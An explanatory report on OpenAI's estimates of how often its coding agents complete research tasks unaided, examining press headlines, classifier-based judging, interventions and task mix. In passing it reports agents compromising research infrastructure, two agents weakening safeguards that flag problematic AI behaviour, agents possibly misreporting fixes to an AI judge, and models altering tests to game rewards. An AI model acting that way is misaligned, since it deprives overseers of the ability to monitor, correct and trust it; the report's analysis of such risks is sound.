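# AI agents at OpenAI: 79% unaided success at monitoring training runs, 25% at writing serving code

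## What OpenAI reported and what the headline said

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often AI agents complete AI research tasks without human help. The estimates cover tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents between 1 August and 18 October 2026. Agents completed an estimated 79% of the tasks of monitoring training runs and 25% of the tasks of writing the code that runs and serves models. AI researchers call a system's abilities jagged when it does well at one task and badly at another that looks no harder. The November figures here come from press coverage, mainly EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which reported the 79% and the 25% the next day, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), published on 20 November.

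### The work behind the two figures

A coding agent is a language model that works through a task on a computer by itself, writing code, running commands and reading the results. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new message after each answer, an agent keeps working until it finishes or gets stuck. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's agent Codex, makes much the same distinction. Users give an agent a task with many steps, and it inspects files, runs commands and creates or changes documents on its own. The study found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex.

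OpenAI counted only delegated tasks, meaning tasks that a researcher chose to hand to an agent. Researchers may do a job themselves if they expect an agent to botch it or if explaining it would take longer than doing it, and those jobs are not in the count.

Training sets a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine how it responds. In a training run, many chips adjust those numbers using data, for hours or months. Monitoring a training run means watching its measurements and logs for signs of trouble, such as a machine failure, corrupt data, or a sudden rise in the model's measured error. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the list of research tasks that OpenAI used in September to sort its agents' work, defines monitoring more broadly, to include watching test runs and getting a faulty run back on course.

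After training, a model has to answer requests. "Inference" is computing an answer, and "serving" is delivering answers to users or other programs, often to a great many at once. Inference and serving code is the software that does both. A task of this kind might be to make the same chips handle more simultaneous conversations without slowing any of them down.

Both of OpenAI's percentages are unaided success rates: the estimated share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention. To count, a task has to meet two conditions. The work must have succeeded, and nobody may have stepped in along the way. If *S* is the share of all tasks that ended in success, and *H* is the share of those successes in which a person intervened, then

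unaided success rate = *S* × (1 − *H*).

An unaided success rate of 25% can therefore describe very different situations. The agents might never receive help and succeed at only a quarter of their tasks, which would make them useless for most of the work. Or they might succeed at every task but need a person's help with three quarters of them, in which case they would be useful to anyone willing to supervise them.

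### A company's estimates from everyday use

These figures are OpenAI's estimates from its own staff's everyday use of agents, not benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, the same for every model, usually with an agreed way of marking the answers, so outsiders can often repeat the test. OpenAI's tasks were whatever needed doing at the company in those weeks and seemed worth giving to an agent, and nobody outside can run them again.

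An advantage of using OpenAI's records is that the tasks arose in the company's real code and on its real machines, and somebody wanted the result, whereas benchmark tasks tend to be tidy and self-contained. But the 79% and the 25% come from two separate collections of tasks, which may have differed in length, difficulty or how well they were explained to the agent. The gap of 54 percentage points therefore shows how agents did on the work researchers gave them, and is weaker evidence of how much better agents are at monitoring training runs than at writing serving code.

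OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. It gave that definition in its first publication on the subject, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026), which has the same main title as the November one. There OpenAI reported how much its researchers used agents, how much code they wrote and how many experiments they ran. It also gave success rates for January to July, sorted by how long each task would take a person, and called its measurement efforts "still preliminary".

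The November publication expands on the earlier one. OpenAI organised it by the inputs to research (such as agent use, its cost relative to human labour, and where researchers put their time), the process of research, and its outputs, such as code and experiments. It adds a staff survey and interviews to the usage records. Recorded use also grew a great deal between the two publications. In mid-August, the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. By October, The Rundown AI reported, agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had, on average, at least four agents running at once at the daily peak. Running time doesn't measure quality, but these figures show that OpenAI estimated success rates for a routine part of its work.

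OpenAI says it published the results because of recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. If agents can do most of the work of building their successors, progress could become much faster and harder to control, and OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to track this publicly. The company also has an interest in its agents looking capable. It offers Codex to outside customers, and in September it announced that it had met its own goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. But if OpenAI only wanted to advertise its agents, it would have had little reason to publish the 25% figure or its interviewees' complaints about agents' research judgment and "AI slop", which The Rundown AI also reported.

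The period was unusual. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it placed further security restrictions on its Astra model. The count of delegated tasks starts on 1 August, when teams were still rearranging their work around the new controls, so "everyday use" in those weeks included a fair amount of disruption. It is unclear whether this raised or lowered either percentage.

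### The headline against the measure

Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half …*, covered the publication for the technology news site TechRadar on 21 November. When shared as a link, the article had a shorter headline, "AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering", with a description underneath that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". The contrast between the two kinds of work is real, and the 79% is OpenAI's own number, but several of the words around the numbers change the numbers' meaning.

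The 79% is the share of monitoring tasks that agents completed unaided, not the share of "checks," the word used in the headline. An agent that watches a run for eight hours and reads the logs every ten minutes makes about fifty checks within a single task. The figure also doesn't measure what share of the faults in training runs agents catch, though the headline could give that impression. To calculate that, OpenAI would need to know how many faults occurred, including any that the agents missed. Nor does the 79% show how often agents raised a false alarm. Someone deciding whether to leave an expensive run in an agent's care overnight would want both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. "Ace" is generous too, since about one monitoring task in five did not end in unaided success.

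The claim that agents "fail 75%" of inference coding tasks comes from subtracting the 25% unaided success rate from 100%. The remaining 75% can include tasks that succeeded after a person stepped in, so it isn't a failure rate. There may be many such tasks. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. Suppose, for illustration, that the same were true of serving code. The 25% of tasks that succeeded unaided would then be less than half of all successes, so more than 50% of tasks would have succeeded in the end. Neither EconoTimes nor The Rundown AI reports how many serving-code tasks succeeded with help, so the true failure rate could be well below 75% or close to it.

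Judging by the other press accounts, TechRadar also appears to have added the word "complex". EconoTimes describes the category as writing code for model inference and serving, without limiting it to harder cases.

The phrase "core software engineering" goes furthest beyond what the 25% figure measured. The figure covers only inference and serving code, but researchers at an AI company also write code to prepare data, set up experiments, test models and keep training runs going. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work in September, it found that research and infrastructure code had been the dominant category in January and that the amount had grown since. An agent could do badly at serving code and well at much of this other programming, or the reverse, so the success rate in one category isn't enough to judge agents' software engineering as a whole.

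TechRadar's summary for search engines said AI researchers were "burning up to $23,000 a day" on agents. According to EconoTimes, $23,000 was the 90th percentile of daily use in October, so about a tenth of researchers used more than that. The figure is based on the list prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and nobody actually paid it. The median researcher's use came to $2,400 a day.

Other outlets kept closer to what OpenAI measured. The Rundown AI's title said that agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers two to four hours. That sounds like half of all such work at OpenAI, but the article's opening sentence specifies "delegated" tasks. EconoTimes had the plainest headline and kept the word "estimated".

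Even when the percentages are worded carefully, their reliability depends largely on how OpenAI decided that a task had succeeded. For the September publication, an agentic classifier (an AI system) read the records and judged the outcomes, so any systematic error in its judgments would affect the percentages. The choice of tasks can also affect them. OpenAI cautioned that success rose between March and October, but that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents over that period. A success rate can rise just because people learn which tasks agents do well and assign them more of those.

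Tests in which the evaluators pick the tasks avoid this difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from such tests by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR examined the abilities of publicly available models that are relevant to speeding up AI research, and concluded that those abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

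## How OpenAI judged success from its usage records

OpenAI had to use stored records to decide what each task had been and whether the agent had completed it, whereas METR's evaluators can decide what counts as a correct result before a test begins. OpenAI described its procedure in September and updated at least part of it before November.

### From a session to a percentage

The procedure starts with a session, the record of one stretch of work by an agent. A session typically contains the researcher's instructions, the commands the agent ran, their output, and anything else the researcher typed along the way. OpenAI's usage figures cover most, but not all, of its researchers' work with agents because the tools change so quickly. For at least part of the September analysis, the company used a random 2% of conversations from January to July.

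The agentic classifier then estimated how long a person would need for each task and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

The time estimate determines a task's human-time band, such as two to four hours. Nobody at OpenAI was timed doing the same task by hand. METR, by contrast, scores a task's difficulty by how long human testers took to finish it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Estimates are a reasonable substitute when there are thousands of tasks, and OpenAI uses them elsewhere. Johnston and colleagues, for instance, estimated how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that people gave to Codex. They found that the share of individual users who had requested at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

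But a classifier that estimates a task's length after the event may overestimate it because the agent struggled. Failures would then be concentrated in the long bands and successes in the short ones, even if the tasks had been equally long.

To judge success, OpenAI used only tasks for which it could find a "ground truth outcome", meaning evidence of what actually happened. For a programming task, that might be a test that the new code passes, or a colleague's decision to accept the code. For a training run, it might be the run's later measurements. OpenAI dropped tasks whose outcome the classifier labelled uncertain, so for any group of tasks

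success rate = successes ÷ (successes + failures).

OpenAI also counted interventions, and in September it reported them separately from success. The November figures combine the two.

The September graph of success rates over time leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 different users. The user minimum is stricter, since 50 people can hardly produce fewer than 50 sessions. It prevents a few heavy users from determining a whole month's rate, but the rate can still be imprecise. With 50 independent sessions and a true success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. If the November categories were that small, the 79% and 25% figures would be rough, but the 54-point gap between them would still be much too large to be due to chance.

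Another difficulty is that sessions and tasks don't always match. A researcher might set four agents on the same bug and keep the first fix that works. Counted by session, that could be one success and three failures, though the researcher got what they wanted. Counting by session can also overstate success. If an agent fails, the researcher might start a new session with much better instructions, which the second agent follows without interruption. The second session looks like an unaided success, even though the researcher's help made the difference. The effect on the rates would depend on how often each of these happens, and for which kinds of work.

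### Epoch AI's classification of research work

To compare monitoring with serving code, OpenAI also needed to label tasks by type. In September it used the classification that Epoch AI had published in June. Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and the tasks in each. The closest entry for an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first listed task is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That describes almost everything an AI engineer does, so Epoch AI wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks, grouped into six phases.

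| Phase | Work it covers | Tasks of interest here |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing inference and serving code; building environments |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Monitoring training runs |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | |
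| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | |

An environment is software in which a model is tested, trained by reward, or run as an agent. Building one means writing code, so it belongs under Build with the other programming.

Epoch AI divides serving work between two phases, Run and Build. Run has three groups of tasks: monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy, and "inference reliability engineering", which means keeping a live service stable, fast and quick to recover. Build includes writing the software behind that service. An agent that restarts a crashed server is doing Run work. If it then rewrites the faulty code, possibly in the same session, it is doing Build work.

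How the classifier labels such mixed sessions can affect the success rates. Epoch AI's definition of monitoring includes getting a run back on course, which may require some programming. If an agent watches a run for ten minutes, finds a fault, and spends five hours rewriting the code that feeds data to the model, the classifier could easily label that session as programming. If it did so regularly, the sessions left under monitoring would be mostly those in which little went wrong, and the success rate for monitoring would rise. Epoch AI called its list a first attempt and suggested, among other improvements, reducing the overlap between categories.

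Large differences between the categories are unsurprising, because Epoch AI's staff split any task on the list if they thought AI would plausibly take over some parts of it much earlier than others. A coarser list might have combined monitoring and live serving under "operations" and produced a single rate somewhere in between.

Epoch AI rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and corrects it. At level 5, AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. OpenAI's unaided success rate comes closest to measuring how often agents reach level 5. An agent that needed one correction before succeeding would be nearer to level 4. Epoch AI's staff assigned the ratings by judgment and called the approach "quite subjective". They suggested that companies could also sort their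 internal usage records by task, which OpenAI later did.

In September, though, OpenAI applied the classification only to the amount of text its agents processed, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Technical help and monitoring had grown notably since January, while high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents produced. OpenAI didn't yet break down success rates by type of work. It had to combine the two analyses to get the November rates for monitoring and serving code. EconoTimes' descriptions of the November categories fit Epoch AI's list, which suggests that OpenAI kept using it, but the article doesn't name the list.

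### The "updated methodology"

EconoTimes reports that OpenAI used an "updated methodology" in November to compare agents' success in March and October. The press coverage doesn't explain what OpenAI changed or how the update affected the results. It is also unclear whether the 79% and 25% figures both come from the updated method.

The change could have been minor or large enough to matter. OpenAI may have used a newer model for the classification, drawn a different sample, or changed its rule about uncertain outcomes. Any of these could raise or lower a success rate even if the agents stayed the same, so the difference between a September figure and a November one is not reliable evidence of progress. The March and October figures are safer to compare with each other, since OpenAI apparently produced both with the updated method.

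### Dropping the uncertain outcomes

Leaving out tasks whose outcome nobody can establish is sensible because it avoids guessing, but those tasks probably differ from the rest. A researcher who gives up on a hopeless session may close it without comment, and if OpenAI dropped many such sessions, its success rates would be too high. A researcher who gets a good answer may also copy it and leave without comment, and dropping those sessions would make the rates too low.

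The problem may be worse for serving code than for monitoring. A change meant to speed up a service can pass its tests on the day the agent writes it and prove useless under real traffic a week later, after the session has ended. By contrast, a training run eventually finishes or breaks down, and its measurements show which.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI followed its September rule in November and dropped a fifth of the tasks in each category. The 79% would then apply to only four fifths of the monitoring tasks, so the known unaided successes would make up 63% of all monitoring tasks. If every dropped task was also an unaided success, the rate would be 83%. The same calculation for serving code gives a range of 20% to 40%. Agents would still have done better at monitoring, but the gap could be anywhere from 23 to 63 percentage points.

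The exclusions could explain the whole gap only if OpenAI dropped about 35% of the tasks in each category, every dropped serving-code task was an unaided success, and no dropped monitoring task was. That is very unlikely, so the exclusions probably didn't create the gap, though they could well have distorted its size.

### What counts as an intervention

If a researcher writes "you've broken the cache, undo that", the agent clearly needed help. But researchers send messages for many other reasons. They may be answering a reasonable question, approving a command that needs a person's permission under security rules, or changing their minds about what they want. If OpenAI counted all of these messages as interventions, the unaided success rate would partly depend on how often researchers write to the agent.

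*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), another OpenAI study, took a similar measurement among academic scientists. It analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 scientists and found that, on average, they asked for an answer to be clarified, checked or revised after about one third of requests. The scientists were mostly not supervising long-running agents, so the figure can't be applied to OpenAI's researchers. It does show that follow-ups are common, and many of them needn't mean that the AI had made a mistake, since someone can ask for a check and find that the answer was right.

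Liao and colleagues also found that, within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when a request required more expertise. If OpenAI's researchers behave the same way, they will step in more often on specialised work. Serving code is specialised, and a mistake in it can interrupt a service that many people use, so a careful engineer might question every decision an agent makes. An agent that monitors a training run overnight may get no messages until morning. Part of the difference between the 79% and the 25% could come from how closely people supervised the agents.

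A session record may also omit some of the help a researcher gives. The researcher can correct a file by hand after the agent has finished, or solve the hardest part of a problem before writing the instructions. A classifier that reads only the session would probably count it as an unaided success in either case.

### An AI judge of AI agents' work

Using AI to judge the outcomes makes it practical to study so many sessions, but an AI judge can make mistakes that are hard to notice. Much of a session record is the agent's own writing, so if the agent wrongly reports that it fixed a bug, the judge may accept the report. The risk is greater if the judge and the agent are similar models, because they may miss the same flaws. The researcher who asked for the work can often judge it better, having tried to use the result.

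EconoTimes reported that, according to OpenAI's incident report of 20 October, two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. EconoTimes did not connect the incident to the success rates, but it is a good reason to keep the usage records, and the system that judges them, out of the agents' reach.

METR's recent tests give some idea of how well models judge work that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models should find it much easier to check whether a training run recovered after a crash than to grade philosophy. The METR result is more relevant to the parts of programming that tests don't cover, such as whether other engineers can maintain the code.

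OpenAI's requirement of a ground truth outcome should help the classifier judge success, because it limits the classifier to tasks with some evidence to go on. But the success rates then describe only those tasks. If agents do worse on work that is hard to check, the rates will overstate their success across all the work they receive.

Even when experienced humans evaluate a model, the result can depend on how they classify a few difficult cases. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR tried to estimate an OpenAI model's "time horizon", meaning how long humans need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR produced three estimates, depending on how it treated certain runs, and considered none of them robust. When it counted those runs as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. OpenAI's classifier also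 has to classify sessions with ambiguous endings, and it does so on tasks that nobody designed for testing.

The usual way to test an AI judge is to have people label a random sample of the same sessions, preferably without seeing the judge's answers. OpenAI said in September that success rates are "complex to develop and validate". EconoTimes' account of the November publication includes no figure for how often the classifier and human reviewers agreed.

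Some of the September evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also fell. These declines fit staff reports that agents are good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. But they only show that researchers ask colleagues for help less often, which would also happen if agents gave quick answers of mixed quality, and they can't confirm a particular success rate.

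How much could errors by the judge matter? Suppose the judge only has to decide whether each task was an unaided success. Let *p* be the true rate, *a* the share of true successes that the judge recognises, and *b* the share of true failures that it recognises, where "failure" includes any task that needed help. The judge will then report a rate of

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

The reported success rate includes both the successes the judge recognises and the failures it mistakes for successes. For example, if a judge recognises 90% of successes (*a* = 0.9) and 80% of failures (*b* = 0.8), a true success rate of 79% would appear as about 75%, and a true rate of 25% as about 38%. The gap would shrink from 54 percentage points to about 38, because the reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by *a* + *b* − 1, which here is 0.7. The gap shrinks in this way whenever the judge is better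 than chance and has the same error rates on both kinds of work.

OpenAI's 79% and 25% are reported rates, so the true rates have to be calculated from them. If the classifier had made exactly these errors, the true rates of unaided success would be about 84% for monitoring training runs and 7% for writing serving code. The gap between the two tasks would then be wider than OpenAI's figures suggest.

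The gap could look larger than it is if the judge made different errors on the two kinds of work. It might be too generous about monitoring, because a fault that the agent missed may leave no trace in the session. It might be too strict about serving code if the proof that a change worked comes later. Suppose it recognised 95% of successes but only 50% of failures in monitoring, and 60% of successes and 95% of failures in serving code. True success rates of 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points, would then appear as 77% and 27%, close to the 79% and 25% that OpenAI reported.

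Only much larger errors could produce the whole gap. If agents succeeded unaided at half of the tasks in each category, the judge would have to count at least 58% of monitoring failures as successes and miss at least half of the serving-code successes. A comparison with human labels should quickly reveal errors of that size, provided that reviewers checked the two kinds of work separately. A single accuracy figure for all tasks could hide them, because overcounting successes in one category can offset undercounting them in the other.

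## Success rates by type and length of task

In its November estimates, OpenAI groups delegated tasks by type of work and by how long a person would need to do them. It compares success rates between March and October only for the grouping by length.

| Delegated tasks | Period (2026) | Unaided success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **By type** | | |
| Monitoring training runs | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
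| Communication | 1 August to 18 October | 69% |
| Building, all tasks | 1 August to 18 October | 43% |
| Building environments | 1 August to 18 October | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |
| **By length** | | |
| Two to four hours | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours | October | 35% |

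EconoTimes reported the 79% and 25% success rates and all four rates by task length, and The Rundown AI repeated the rates by length. Neither outlet mentioned the other three rates, which also come from OpenAI.

Every task has both a type and a length, so the two halves of the table overlap. A three-hour monitoring task from early October could count towards both the 79% and the 46%. Readers also can't average the rows to get a rate for all delegated work, because neither outlet gives the number of tasks in each group.

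The table also covers only part of Epoch AI's six-phase classification. It has overall rates for building and communicating, and a rate for one part of running. The two outlets give no rates for the other three phases (deciding what to work on, designing experiments and analysing results), so agents may have done better than 79% or worse than 25% at some other kind of work.

### Engineering beyond serving code

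The closest figure to a success rate for engineering is the 43% for building, which covers both code and datasets. The headline about "core software engineering" uses only the 25% rate for serving code. By the building figure, agents did worse at engineering than at monitoring (79%), but the gap was 36 percentage points rather than the 54 between the headline's two numbers.

Environments and serving code both had success rates well below the 43% average for building, so agents must have done better than 43% on the other building tasks, taken together. How much better depends on how common the two weak categories were. If they made up a fifth of building tasks, in equal numbers, agents would have completed about 47% of the remaining tasks without help. If they made up half, again in equal numbers, the figure would have been about 59%.

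Communication tasks had a success rate of 69%, much closer to the rate for monitoring than to the rate for building. The communication rate probably depends more on the classifier's judgment than the building rate does, because there is no automatic test of whether a status update is good. A colleague's reply might be the only evidence of how useful the update was.

### Longer tasks and human help

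Agents succeeded less often at longer tasks, but length made less difference than type. In October, the success rate for tasks of four to eight hours was 11 points lower than for tasks of two to four hours. The rates for monitoring training runs and writing serving code were 54 points apart. If every monitoring task had been in the shorter band and every serving-code task in the longer one, length would explain only about 11 points of that gap, based on the October rates. Length could matter more if many monitoring tasks would take a person less than two hours, or many serving-code tasks more than eight. The press accounts give no success rates for tasks that short or that long.

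The success rate also fell more slowly with task length than it would if an agent were equally likely to go wrong in each hour's worth of work. Under that assumption, completing a six-hour task is like completing two three-hour tasks in a row. An agent with a 46% chance of completing each half would complete the whole task 21% of the time (0.46 × 0.46), but OpenAI's October estimate for the longer band was 35%. The same calculation for March gives 5%, while OpenAI's estimate was 13%.

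One possible reason is that agents find and repair some of their own mistakes. Another is that researchers choose long tasks more carefully than short ones, delegating a day's work only if it is well defined and easy to check. In that case, the 35% would reflect a favourable selection of long tasks, and agents would do worse on the ones researchers kept for themselves.

In the six months before OpenAI's September publication, over half of the successes in the longer band involved at least one intervention. In October, agents completed 35% of the tasks in that band unaided. If over half of the successes still involved an intervention, agents and researchers together would have completed more than 70% of the tasks.

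It may not have been true by October, though, and OpenAI had updated its method in the meantime. The unaided rate can rise because more tasks succeed or because people step in less often, and the press figures don't separate the two. Suppose half of all four-to-eight-hour tasks succeeded in both March and October, but people intervened in 74% of the successes in March and 30% in October. The unaided rate would rise from 13% to 35%, matching OpenAI's estimates, while the overall success rate stayed the same.

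Fewer interventions usually save researchers time, but they don't necessarily mean the agents improved. Researchers may have learned to put everything the agent needs into the first message, or stopped interrupting work that was going well. They also had more agents to look after. The Rundown AI reports that agents' daily running time per researcher grew elevenfold, though it doesn't say over what period. A researcher running several agents at once can't follow each as closely as a single one.

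### The rise since March

Between March and October, the unaided success rate for tasks of two to four hours doubled, rising 23 percentage points. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose 22 points, to more than two and a half times its March level. By October, agents completed the longer tasks more often than they had completed the shorter ones in March.

The page title of Udinmwen's TechRadar article gave the October figure as 46% of "multi-hour research tasks". That is too broad, because tasks of four to eight hours also take multiple hours, and the rate for those was 35%.

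OpenAI's models very likely got better, which would help explain the rise, but OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed what they assigned to agents. EconoTimes concluded that the figures therefore "do not isolate changes in capability". The Rundown AI wrote outright that the mix of tasks had changed. The September publication supports this, at least for the months up to August, because besides the growth in monitoring, OpenAI cited internal data and its staff's impressions that the mix was changing.

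A change in the mix can raise the average a great deal by itself. Imagine that researchers delegate only two kinds of work, monitoring and serving code, and that agents always succeed unaided at 79% of the first and 25% of the second. At the start, monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks. The average success rate is then

0.20 × 79% + 0.80 × 25% ≈ 36%.

Some months later, researchers have learned that agents are good at monitoring, and it makes up 60% of the tasks:

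0.60 × 79% + 0.40 × 25% ≈ 57%.

The average has risen by almost 22 points, although the agents are no better at either kind of work. OpenAI's estimates rose by about the same amount between March and October.

In this example, each 10-point increase in monitoring's share adds 5.4 points to the average success rate, because the two rates are 54 points apart. To produce the whole 23-point rise in the shorter band, monitoring's share would have had to grow by about 43 points, which is a lot for seven months. OpenAI's September data don't show whether its share grew that much, because OpenAI measured text rather than tasks, and every category grew.

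The March rates are another reason to doubt that the mix of tasks explains everything. In the example, the average can't fall below 25%, the rate for serving code, even if researchers delegate no monitoring, but OpenAI's estimates for March were 23% and 13%. If agents were as capable in March as in the autumn, researchers must have been giving them a lot of work that was even less likely to succeed than serving code. That is possible, especially for the longer tasks, but some real improvement seems more likely. OpenAI's September analysis, which used the earlier method, also found that success generally increased between January and July in several human-time bands.

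A real improvement in agents may come only partly from better models. An agent also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A better harness or a larger budget can help the same model finish more tasks. In mid-August, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent time a day at list prices. By October this had risen to $2,400, which EconoTimes reports was 62% more than in September. OpenAI said that changes in harnesses and in the models' behaviour, a shift to more expensive models, and greater activity could all have contributed to the latest increase. Some of the extra spending may have paid for additional attempts or more checking on each task.

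The people delegating also changed. At the start of the year, the median researcher used agents only modestly, so the March figures may over-represent the work of early enthusiasts. By August, daily use was normal. OpenAI also hired people and moved staff into safety work. It estimated that contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September. New staff and projects bring different tasks, even if nobody deliberately changes what they give to agents.

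### What sorting by length controls for

Sorting tasks into human-time bands removes one source of error, which is a change in the mix of short and long tasks. If researchers had only started to delegate more short tasks, the average over all tasks would have risen, because agents succeed at short tasks more often, but the rate within each band would have stayed about the same. The rate rose in both bands, so a shift toward short tasks can't be the main explanation.

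Tasks in the same length band can still differ in type. The example with monitoring and serving code would still hold if every task in it took a person three hours. Tasks can also differ in how clearly the researcher describes them, how familiar the code is and how easily the agent can test its work. Finding out why a program crashes may require much more skill than renaming files, even if both take two hours.

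The length of a monitoring task is ambiguous. A person who looks after an eight-hour training run may spend half an hour reading its measurements and the rest of the day on other work. The task could count as eight hours or as half an hour, and neither outlet explains which OpenAI would use. The length is less ambiguous for writing serving code because an engineer usually works on it continuously.

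Researchers can also move work between bands by dividing it up. For example, in March a researcher might have given the agent a whole six-hour job with one difficult decision in the middle, which the agent got wrong. By October, the researcher might make that decision personally and give the agent the two easy parts, each about two and a half hours long. The longer band then has one fewer failure and the shorter band has two more successes, so both success rates rise even if the agent hasn't changed. This is a sensible way to work, but part of the success is due to the researcher's planning.

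OpenAI could partly correct for this by sorting tasks by both type and length, then averaging October's success rates for each combination, weighted by March's mix of tasks. In the example above, the corrected average for the later period would be 36%, the same as at the start, showing that the agents hadn't improved. The press accounts don't mention such a correction. It would require enough tasks in every combination, and it couldn't account for differences that the classifier doesn't record, such as the quality of the instructions.

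### When researchers delegate harder work

As researchers came to trust agents, they may also have handed over work that they would previously have done themselves. The success rate can then fall even while the agents improve.

To see how, start with 60% monitoring and 40% serving code, where the average was 57%. Now let the agents get better at both, from 79% to 85% at monitoring and from 25% to 40% at serving code. Encouraged by this, researchers delegate much more serving code, until it makes up 80% of the tasks. The new average is

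0.20 × 85% + 0.80 × 40% = 49%.

The success rate has dropped by 8 points even though the agents are better at everything they do.

There is some evidence that researchers did delegate harder work. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues found the same trend towards longer tasks among individual users of Codex, who are mostly not AI researchers. The human-time bands partly adjust for this, since longer tasks go into longer bands, but they don't adjust for harder tasks of the same length. If researchers delegated more of those, the increases of 22 and 23 points would understate how much the agents improved.

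Between January and August, OpenAI observed growth in both monitoring, which would have raised the success rates, and higher-level work, which would probably have lowered them. Without the number of tasks of each kind in each band, nobody outside the company can tell which had the larger effect.

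## Why monitoring a run and writing serving code differ

An agent monitoring a training run mostly reads measurements and decides whether to act on them, while an agent writing serving code changes a program that many people may be using at once. This and several other differences could explain why agents succeeded more often at monitoring (79%) than at writing serving code (25%). Tests of agents from 2026 make some of these explanations more likely than others.

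### What a monitoring agent watches

In each training step, the chips run data through the model, measure its error (the loss), and calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. They then adjust the parameters slightly. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters from which the run can restart after a failure.

| Measurement | Usual pattern | What a change may mean |
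|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls quickly, then slowly | A sudden spike can come from bad data or from adjusting the parameters too much at each step |
| Gradient size | Fairly steady | Rapid growth can be an early sign that training is becoming unstable |
| Speed | Steady | A drop can mean a slow machine, a network fault or a delay in loading data |
| Hardware errors | Few, and mostly corrected automatically | A cluster of errors can mean a failing chip or cable |
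| Test scores at checkpoints | Rise unevenly | Falling scores alongside a healthy loss can mean corrupted data |

A crashed machine is easy to notice, because the chips have to combine their results at every step and one crash usually stops the whole run. A machine that stalls is harder to find, because thousands of others wait for it, possibly without any of them reporting an error. Corrupted data can make a run look better than it is. If the same documents appear many times by mistake, the model memorises them and the loss falls faster than it should.

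In reinforcement learning, a model can also game its reward. For example, a model rewarded for writing code that passes tests might learn to alter the tests. Its reward would rise even though its programming hadn't improved, and an agent would have to read samples of the model's work or test it separately to notice. OpenAI lists catching "unsafe or misaligned behavior during training" among the steps of its research, so monitoring there can involve much more than watching for crashes.

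Large training runs fail often. Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, according to figures from its 2024 report cited in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026). Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

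Vashishtha, an engineer who manages software updates for AI data centres, also gives a rough estimate of the time lost to failures. If a run fails every three hours and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure wastes about 15 minutes of training on average. Finding the fault, replacing the machine and restarting might take another 15 minutes, so the run loses a sixth of its time. An agent that cut this second delay to five minutes would reduce the loss to a ninth. On 16,000 chips, that would be like adding nearly 900 more.

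Restarting after a crash is fairly routine, but responding to a loss spike takes more judgment. Many spikes subside by themselves, and going back to a checkpoint would then throw away good work. If the run doesn't recover, every hour of waiting is wasted. The agent may also have to decide whether to skip some data, remove a suspect machine or wake someone up.

To choose well, it needs to know the cause, and the symptoms can be misleading. Vashishtha writes that a bad cable can look like a software fault, and a dip in power can look like a failing chip. In one case, an update to the chips' built-in software lowered their power limit, which slowed a standard training benchmark by 5%. The engineers behind the update expected this, but nobody told the team that checks training speed. An agent monitoring a run on those chips could have seen the slowdown but found no explanation in the run's logs.

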